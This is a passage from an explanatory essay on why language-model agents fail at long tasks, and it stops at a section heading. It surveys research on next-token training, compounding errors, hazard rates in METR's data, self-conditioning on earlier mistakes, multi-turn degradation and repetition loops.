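They then tried a similar idea on real text. A second model read the text from right to left, and the main model learned to predict the second model's internal summary of the upcoming text. The table compares models with 8 billion parameters. The multi-token version predicted one extra token, and a coding or maths problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

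| Benchmark | Next token only | One extra token | Summary of later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 76.6% |
| MBPP (coding) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 35.1% |

These gains are much smaller than on the star graph, and ordinary training still scored highest on school maths. The summaries also roughly doubled the computation needed for training. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), which developed the version with separate output layers, had found no improvement on multiple-choice questions at 7 billion parameters. Multi-token prediction is nevertheless common, and Mahajan and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-3 and Nemotron-3 among the models that use it. All these benchmarks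 consist of short problems, so we can learn little from them about whether looking a few tokens ahead helps an agent through hundreds of steps.

Another option is to keep next-token training and change the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted a later point on the path into the training examples as a subgoal. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, models could then complete the task by writing their own subgoals first. This works because the distant goal now appears in the text before the decision that depends on it.

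### What a perfect predictor would do

The standard defence of next-token training is the chain rule of probability:

P( x(1), …, x(T) ) = Π(t) P( x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1) )

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. So a model that got every next-token probability exactly right would reproduce any distribution over whole texts, including texts in which the writer plans ahead and finishes a long task. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this. In the star graph, the prompt gives the goal, so the correct probability for the right first node is 1. The training objective therefore gives a higher loss to a model that guesses than to one that assigns this probability.

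Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make the argument more precise. They prove that the best possible next-token predictor scores a token *y* after a text *s* as

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

where r is the immediate value of the token and V summarises the value of every continuation that could follow it. Looking ahead is therefore part of the optimum. They conclude that the problem lies in reaching the optimum, and not in the objective itself.

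That qualification matters a lot in practice. The proof assumes a model that can represent any function from texts to scores, and it leaves out the errors of real training. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a real model has to estimate V from the earlier text alone, which may be very difficult, and they checked their results only on tiny models. The chain rule also holds for any distribution of training text, so a perfect predictor of ordinary text would reproduce abandoned projects and unanswered forum threads as faithfully as finished work.

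The dispute is therefore about what models learn in practice, and here the star graph turns out to be weaker evidence than it first appeared. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that standard training fails even on graphs of nine nodes with a constant supply of new examples. But small models could learn the task by next-token training after any of several modest changes:

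- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes during training
- naming a random node on the correct arm as the target, instead of always the last one
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars

Frydenlund argues that each change gives the model easier versions of the problem to learn from, such as tracing back one connection before tracing back four. Some of the changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut can't be the whole cause. Huang and colleagues' results fit this account. They also trained models on trees that branch at every node, where the next-token models did improve with more data, though multi-token prediction usually remained ahead.

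Frydenlund calls the broader claim against next-token training unfounded or at least extremely limited, which seems right if the claim is that such training cannot teach a model to look ahead. But all of Frydenlund's methods stopped working as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs had only five arms. A narrower claim still holds: next-token training can leave a decisive step unlearned when the data allows an easier way to predict everything around it. Nobody has established how often this happens in the vast and varied text that developers use to train large models.

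Later training can also correct some of what next-token training misses. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, next-token training tends to keep a reasonable probability on good answers even when the total loss over a long text is high. Drawing many answers and checking them can then find a good one, and reinforcement learning can make it more likely. Even the failed star-graph models could benefit, since a model that guesses between two arms will be right about half the time, and checking whether a path ends at the goal is easy. This gets much harder when a task contains many such decisions and only the final result is checked. With 20 independent two-way guesses, only about one attempt in a million would get all of them right.

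## Do small errors add up until the task is lost?

A long task can fail even when each step is much more reliable than a guess. The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made it. He presented it in several talks in 2023, including a keynote at MIT that July, which the notes *Objective-Driven AI* summarise. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

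P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially as *n* grows. In posts copied on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make *e* smaller but argues that it can't eliminate the problem. He wanted models that stop being autoregressive but keep their fluency. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls autoregressive models "doomed", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

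The formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The arithmetic is correct and helps explain why longer tasks fail more often. But there is little evidence that real agents meet all these assumptions, and an agent can fail its task without stalling.

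### Pessimism and rapid progress from one formula

The same formula works for whole steps. If an agent carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability p^n. To find the longest task it can complete with success rate *s*, set p^n = s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
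|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The formula supports both pessimism and optimism about long tasks. An agent with 99% step accuracy has about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 steps, but raising its accuracy by less than one point, to 99.9%, makes the achievable task ten times longer. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons is therefore compatible with the formula, and a success on a long task can't refute it, because a small enough error rate would explain any success.

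In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that at an error rate of 0.1% per token, the chance of a fully correct text falls to half after about 700 tokens. An even chance of getting through 100,000 tokens without an error would require a rate of about seven in a million. Agents complete many tasks that take far more than 700 tokens, so either tokens that ruin the task are extremely rare or agents recover from many of their errors.

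### What counts as an error

Suppose a model writes a wrong intermediate result, notices and corrects it. If the set of correct answers includes texts that correct themselves, the wrong result never took the model outside it. Only a token that rules out every correct ending would count as an error. The no-recovery assumption is then true by definition, and independence isn't needed either, because the chain rule gives

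P(correct) = Π(t) (1 − e(t))

where e(t) is the chance of a fatal token at position *t* when none has come before. The remaining question is whether e(t) stays constant. If it were 1% for the first 100 tokens and zero afterwards, the chance of a correct answer would stay at 37% however long the text became. Experiments that score single steps do find that the error rate changes during a run.

If "error" has its everyday meaning, recovery matters a great deal. Miranda suggests an alternative in which the model is either on track or off track. It leaves the track with probability *e* per step and returns with probability *r*. Starting on track, its chance of being on track after *n* steps is

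r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)^n

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, this levels off at 91%, while LeCun's formula falls toward zero. Both formulas use the same error rate for an agent that is on track, so the difference comes entirely from the 10% chance of recovery. Recovery is realistic when something can reveal the error, such as a failed test or a proof checker that rejects an invalid step. It is less realistic when the agent has sent a message to the wrong person and gets no sign of the mistake. Miranda proposes checking which formula fits real systems better, but gives no results.

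### What imitation can guarantee

A model trained only to continue text from its training data may make mistakes unlike anything in that data, and then have to continue from them. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It is an example of an older problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies the recorded actions of an expert. A self-driving car trained on recordings of good driving may drift slightly towards the edge of the road, where it has few examples to copy.

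Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner makes mistakes at a rate ε in situations the expert would reach, and each bad step costs up to one point. In the worst case, its first mistake leaves it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong. In a task of *H* steps, a first mistake at step 1 costs *H* points, one at step 2 costs *H* − 1, and so on. The expected loss is at most

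ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the worst-case loss is about 5 points, compared with 0.1 if mistakes don't spread. Doubling the number of steps raises the worst case to about 20 points, but the loss without spreading only to 0.2. Some methods reduce the growth from quadratic to linear by letting the learner act and asking the expert what the learner should have done. This works if the expert can take over after any single wrong action with little loss.

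For years, this seemed to make long tasks fundamentally hard to learn from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much depends on the loss. The quadratic result applies to training that counts wrong actions, whereas next-token training uses the logarithm of the probability. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected shortfall is at most

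8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

Here *R* is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from and *N* is the number of recorded runs. The length *H* doesn't appear, but the bound is free of it only under three conditions:

- One of the available models matches the expert exactly.
- The total reward doesn't grow with the length of the task.
- The number of available models doesn't grow with length either. A transformer roughly meets this condition because it uses the same parameters at every step.

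The proof compares whole runs. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they are in the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. The guarantee therefore needs no extra penalty for the unfamiliar situations a learner may reach after a mistake. When experts vary, as human writers do in how they continue a text, the guarantee improves more slowly with data, but it still doesn't get worse with length under the same conditions.

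This doesn't contradict LeCun's arithmetic, because Foster and colleagues limit the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. A longer run must therefore have a lower average error rate per step. Their theorem gives a reason to doubt that *e* is a constant. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the learner's shortfall. The results of their small tests on language generation were mostly similar, though less clear.

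The hardest condition to meet is an exact match, since no practical model can represent the full distribution of text on the internet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without an exact match. They compared distributions over whole texts by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. If the best available model is at distance ε² from the truth, next-token training can choose one at a distance of roughly ε²H, up to the maximum. So amplification returns in much the same form as in LeCun's formula, where the chance of at least one error is about eH when eH is small.

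Rohatgi and colleagues then asked how far a better algorithm could reduce the extra factor of *H*:

- With unlimited computation, a method that compares whole sequences can keep the factor constant at any length, but the optimisation it requires is impractical.
- Any method that minimises a sum of losses for separate tokens has a factor that grows at least in proportion to length in some cases. The proof assumes separate parameters for each position, which transformers don't have, and its example has an extremely small ε².
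- For simple models that score tokens by a weighted sum of fixed features, no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of the length. This depends on a standard assumption from cryptography, and it leaves room for growth as slow as, say, the square root of the length.

They also found an efficient algorithm that divides the factor by any chosen constant, but only for simple models with a vocabulary of two tokens. All these limits are worst cases, so they show that amplification can happen, but not how large it is in a current model. They also apply only to imitation, not to reinforcement learning.

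### A few tokens that matter

Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that LeCun's formula treats all tokens alike. They argue that only about 5–10% are "key tokens", where a wrong choice damages the whole answer, and that the rest follow almost automatically from the nearby text. With *k* key tokens among *n*, they write

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

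where e_non is the error rate of the other tokens and is close to zero.

This is a large correction. With an error rate of 1% per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance of being correct if every token can ruin it, but a 40% chance if only 90 key tokens can. If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, though, the chance still falls exponentially with length, and at 10,000 tokens it is 0.01%.

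In Arbuzov and colleagues' model, reliability avoids exponential decay only if *k* grows more slowly than *n*. If *k* grows like the logarithm of *n*, reliability falls as a power of length, and if *k* stops growing, reliability levels off. e_non must also keep falling towards zero, since even a tiny constant error rate adds up over enough tokens. They assume that *k* grows slowly, reasoning that even a book depends on a limited number of facts. That may be reasonable for an essay on one subject, but it fits agents poorly, because a task with twice the horizon needs twice as many effective actions, and the agent has to choose each of them.

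Arbuzov and colleagues' evidence is also indirect, because it comes from other researchers' experiments. In one, about 9% of tokens became noticeably easier to predict with more distant context. Those tokens depend on distant text, but they may not be the ones that decide whether an answer is right. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a method that raised one benchmark score by 17.9 percentage points by sampling several solutions to a maths problem and taking the most common answer. They wrongly argue that independent errors would make such a gain impossible. If 40% of attempts are right and the wrong ones are spread over many different answers, the most common answer will usually be right, even if errors occur independently in each attempt.

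Their account does offer a plausible explanation of how a model can fail while its output stays fluent. They suggest that after a wrong choice at a key token, the model tends to write text that is consistent with the mistake. The passage is then coherent but built on a false premise, and the error rate of the remaining tokens would look low if they were judged on their own.

### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

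Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, defends exponential decay even for tasks with no difficult choices. Liao defines a model's decision advantage as the probability that the correct conclusion is true, given the model's internal state, minus the probability that it is false. The theorem puts an upper limit on this advantage after *L* steps:

ρ(L) ≤ ρ(0) · e^(−γL), with γ = −ln η

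η is less than 1 and measures how much of the difference between correct and incorrect lines of reasoning remains after each step. The advantage drops below a chosen threshold τ by the critical length L* = ln(ρ(0)/τ)/γ. If 99% of the difference remains after each step and the threshold is half the initial advantage, L* is 69 steps. This is the same calculation as in the table above, with η in place of step accuracy.

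The theorem holds for a single line of reasoning with limited memory, constant noise, no resets and no outside information that could remove the uncertainty. Its most important assumption is that the difference shrinks by at least the factor η at every step. Exponential decay follows almost immediately from this assumption, which Liao says the paper doesn't derive.

There is good reason to doubt the assumption for language models, because earlier tokens stay in the context. Two contexts that differ in one token still differ after 1,000 more tokens, as long as both fit in the context window. The difference can shrink only in the model's internal processing, or when the harness drops old text. It is an empirical question whether a model gradually loses the ability to use information that is still in its context. Agents also constantly get outside information from tool results.

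Liao's three experiments don't settle whether small errors add up until the task is lost. Two of them don't use a language model. One counts how many random attempts it takes to find a single correct sequence of actions, and the other simulates a walk along a line with programmed random reversals. In the third, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o explore text-based game worlds. A basic agent kept returning to the same few rooms, while a modified agent that reset periodically and avoided repeating moves explored more. But the software stored the model's choice for each combination of room and available actions and reused it, so an agent that returned to a room with the same options would repeat its earlier choice. That can produce a loop without any accumulated noise. And because the modified agent had a rule against repetition as well as resets, its improvement can't be credited to resets alone.

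### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Success rates at different task lengths offer another way to test the formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied survival analysis to METR's measurements. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment if the agent hasn't failed yet. Ord proposed that it is constant for each minute a human would need for the task, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of *h* succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability

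S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. Its time horizon at success rate *a* is ln a / ln b times its horizon at rate *b*, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant failure rate fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. Ord took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

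In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), to METR's data. The shape parameter *k* is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On this reading, agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, the opposite of what we would expect if errors compounded.

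But a falling hazard curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Average success is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 47% on 100-minute tasks and 44% on 200-minute tasks. Success falls little between 100 and 200 minutes because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 100 minutes, even though its hazard is constant on every task.

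Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. For the kinds of curve researchers had fitted, no amount of data on average success at each length can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help detect one. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a similar 60-minute task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises, the two short runs should both succeed more often than the long run does, because the second half of the long task is riskier than a fresh start.

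Zhao applied this to two of METR's public data releases and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for the five most capable models, including o3 and GPT-5. This comparison used runs launched at different times to reduce the effect of faults shared by runs launched together. Results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rise, but when Zhao compared all pairs of runs, using only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models did.

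These results depend on several assumptions, including that separate runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Interpreting them as a rise in hazard during a task also assumes that a 30-minute task resembles the first half of a 60-minute one. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the data would look the same. There is now little support for a falling hazard, but METR's data can't yet show whether errors make later errors more likely. To address this, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths.

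### A lost task can keep moving

Compounding errors explain well why agents lose tasks, but they don't by themselves explain why agents stall. LeCun's formula treats a run as either still correct or lost, and it doesn't describe what the agent does once the run is lost. The agent may keep building, like the one that made the game program, or stall, like Funnel's agent, which kept repeating queries. Those queries all succeeded, so measuring step accuracy by counting failed calls would have shown no errors.

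Miranda's two-state alternative comes closer to describing a stall. With a 1% chance of leaving the track and a 10% chance of returning at each step, an agent is off track for an average of 10 steps at a time and for about 9% of a long run. If its chance of returning falls to 1%, those figures rise to 100 steps and half of the run, even though its chance of making a new error hasn't changed. If the agent makes no progress while off track, the average length of its stalls depends entirely on its chance of returning.

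## Do a model's own mistakes cause further mistakes?

An agent that has gone off track may find it harder to recover because of self-conditioning, in which mistakes already in its context make new ones more likely. In experiments that put wrong answers into a model's history, many models made more mistakes afterwards, especially if they answered without reasoning first. The effect was much weaker in the best reasoning models of 2025, which write out their working before they answer. Self-conditioning is easy to confuse with other problems, such as a model carrying a single wrong value forward without making any new mistake, or losing accuracy simply because its context has grown.

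### Knowing the method and carrying it out

A model that fails partway through a long task may lack a correct method, or it may have one and make an error carrying it out. In 2025, researchers disagreed about which of these explained reasoning models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and treated this as a limit on their reasoning.

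Some critics suspected that the models had simply run out of room to write the answer. The paper's reply was that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later gave models 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and none of them reached the limit. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain the failures. (The dispute also covered a river-crossing puzzle, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the versions in the original tests had no solution.)

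A better objection is that the models knew the method. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several leading models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and a model could remember a famous program without being able to work out the moves itself. But the constant-error formula also predicts early mistakes for a model that knows the method and gets about 1% of moves wrong.

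### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution separately by giving the model both the plan and the facts. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn, the experimenter names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running sum. In the paper's example, "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31, "doubt" is −64 and "cable" is −32:

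| Turn | Words | Calculation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 0 + 88 − 31 | 57 |
| 2 | doubt, cable | 57 − 64 − 32 | −39 |

Sinha and colleagues measured both task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistakes so far, and turn accuracy, which measures only whether the model updated its previous answer correctly. If the model wrote 56 on turn 1, then −40 on turn 2 counts as a correct update. A wrong total carried forward doesn't count as a new mistake, so a fall in turn accuracy means the model is making new ones.

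The main test used one word per turn and didn't let the models write out any working. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, and even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly, but had trouble doing so while also keeping a running total.

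In an ordinary run, the context gets longer while mistakes accumulate in it, so either could explain the fall in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring turn accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop since turn 1 comes from length or from something else that changes over the run. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors are responsible, because the length is the same.

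Both effects appeared. Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose, so greater size didn't prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong sums acts as a set of examples of getting sums wrong, and larger models are better at continuing patterns in their context.

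### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models that reason before answering. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result instead of the most likely continuation. The software also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the context, so they may have handled each turn more independently.

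The second explanation has some support, because the models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary models also did better when the experimenters showed them only the most recent turns. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, but their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so this test doesn't show which explanation is right.

Ignoring earlier answers is also unusually easy in this task, because the dictionary and all the words remain in the context and the model can add everything up again. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message to the wrong person has changed the situation it must now deal with.

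Reasoning also let models do far more work in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six. The test measured how much these 2025 models could do within one answer, not how they react to mistakes in earlier ones.

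Other experiments have found that reasoning models are still susceptible to mistakes in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The table shows accuracy on 13 of the 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, chosen because strong open models solved them only some of the time.

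| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only a few points here, and almost none on some of the other competitions. The smaller models lost much more, and often did badly even when told in the prompt that the earlier solution was wrong. On a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, their new attempts were structurally closer to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were.

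Qwen3 models thus appear unaffected by earlier mistakes in one experiment and badly affected in the other. This is probably because the running-sum task lets them ignore their old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told them to examine the wrong solutions, which also contained full reasoning they could imitate. Those solutions came from the strongest open models, so they were not always the tested model's own work. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy gradually declined, while sampling separate answers and taking the most common one improved accuracy.

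In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in chat. They inserted a wrong answer as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the question again without saying the answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they report that performance dropped by 38% in maths and 40% in coding. In further tests with small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated wrong answers rose from one to five. A model may reasonably treat its earlier answer as settled when the user asks again without comment, whereas an agent that gets an error message from a tool has more evidence that something is wrong.

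### A wrong value can persist without new mistakes

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a longer but easier task that scored several abilities separately. For each of 400 records in a ledger, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, had to write a count of the records so far, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. Without added text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. A model can therefore carry a value correctly through a long run, at least when the update is as simple as adding one.

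But the counter was easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine. A list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise duplicates, but it also broke the counter in all 20 runs. The model still copied codes and added the two numbers about as accurately as before. In these runs, the counter's failures started with text from outside, not with the model's own mistakes.

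Serval then changed the counter in the model's history once, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not returned to the true count 20 steps later. By Sinha and colleagues' definition of turn accuracy, the model made no new mistakes, because it correctly added one to the wrong number at every step. A person checking the ledger would see dozens of wrong lines, which could look like severe self-conditioning even though they all came from one error.

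When software stated the correct count before every record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In a test that included the irrelevant text, 15 runs went wrong and each received one reminder. Eight then stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again.

The ledger also shows that error rates can rise for reasons other than past mistakes. The model got worse at recognizing duplicate codes in the second half, as errors rose from about 0.2% of steps to 1.1%. It missed repeats that were far apart and increasingly reported new codes as old ones. To check whether earlier errors caused the rise, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error in the run. The rate still rose, although this comparison includes only five late errors per machine.

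Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a much less forgiving procedure, in which a single wrong digit ruins the result. GPT-OSS-120B had to compute MD5, which turns a message into a 32-character code, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to keep track of four large numbers and pass the right ones to each tool. With the hosting service that worked best, 34 of 105 sessions produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. The other 71 sessions looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers abandoned.

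The success rate is therefore 62% for finished runs but only 20% for all sessions. Under the constant-error formula, 62% over 196 steps corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.8%, and 20% to about 99.2%. These runs show that a model can carry exact information through a long procedure, but not that it does so reliably.

The wrong codes mostly came from errors that spread, as in Serval's ledger. In a typical case, the model put the four numbers in the wrong order, and every later calculation then used bad inputs. Pai and Xian report that each failed run had a single original error. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64 rounds in MD5, and none of the successful runs did. That looks more like a systematic fault in how the model follows the procedure than a gradual effect of its earlier mistakes.

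Removing a model's old reasoning clears out mistakes, but it can also remove information the model still needs. When the software stripped GPT-OSS-120B's earlier reasoning from its context during the MD5 task, the model usually looped or stopped within the first 12 to 24 calls. Moving the same words into its visible replies didn't help. Qwen3, however, kept a running sum without its old reasoning. Besides using different models, the two tests set different tasks. A running sum needs only a total that the model can recompute, while MD5 requires the model to keep its place in a procedure with several kinds of step.

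### Wrong turns in conversation

The same problem appears when a user explains a task gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split tasks with complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The correct answer is five hours. A model that answers before it learns about the melting might say three hours, and that wrong answer is still in the conversation when the last detail arrives.

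Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction was spread across a conversation than when the models got it all at once. Scores for the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as the others. Scores in the best tenth of conversations fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad conversations on the same task more than doubled, so the models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues attribute this partly to models answering too early and then relying too heavily on those answers, and also to long replies and neglect of details from the middle of the conversation.

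GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces in a single message, and 76.6% when it received them gradually and then got a final message restating all of them. It had the same information both times, so the 14-point difference probably comes from the conversation before the restatement. Either the content of that conversation or just its length could have lowered the score.

Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

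Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the drop comes from the model's own replies in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same tasks and five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The gap between giving the instructions all at once and giving them gradually averaged about 0.19 across the models, so replacing the replies recovered roughly a seventh of it. In a smaller test, padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference, which suggests that the replies' content mattered more than their length.

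This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. On tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, 303 of 595 failed conversations succeeded after the edit, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The edit helped most on tasks that involved writing commands for other software, and it hurt on coding tasks, where earlier replies may contain useful work. Since the edit removes good replies as well as bad ones, the average probably understates the harm from the bad ones.

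Liu, Zhu and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), arguing that models lack an understanding of what the user intends, not the ability to do the task. This fits the premature answers well, but it's harder to reconcile with GPT-4o's lower score after the user had restated everything. Whichever explanation is right, further training can reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised the scores of five open models by well over 10 points when they received instructions gradually.

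### Failed agent runs

Conversations and running sums differ from tasks in which agents choose their own actions, so Sinha and colleagues looked at annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text game, WebShop simulates an online shop, and GAIA consists of questions that require web searches and other tools. They looked for failures in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and estimated that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resemble self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

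This is much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment because nobody edited the agents' histories. An agent that misread the request at the start might repeat the same bad search even if its earlier searches were deleted from its history. The estimates also depend on how the researchers interpreted the annotations, and they are shares of failed runs, not of all runs.

Agents can stall in a way that isn't possible in the running-sum task. In that task, the experimenter supplies the next word whether or not the last answer was right, so the task always moves on. An agent chooses its own next step, so if its history leads it to repeat a failed action, it may get the same result and add another copy of the mistake to its context.

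## Why do models repeat text instead of moving on?

Agents can loop even without a failed tool call. A model working alone on a maths problem may write the same sentence until it runs out of tokens. In experiments on small models, such loops start when, after training, the model still finds it hard to identify the next useful step but easy to repeat earlier ones. The loops last because each copy in the context makes another copy more probable. Choosing tokens more randomly breaks many loops, but it doesn't teach the model the useful step.

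### Repetition in early models

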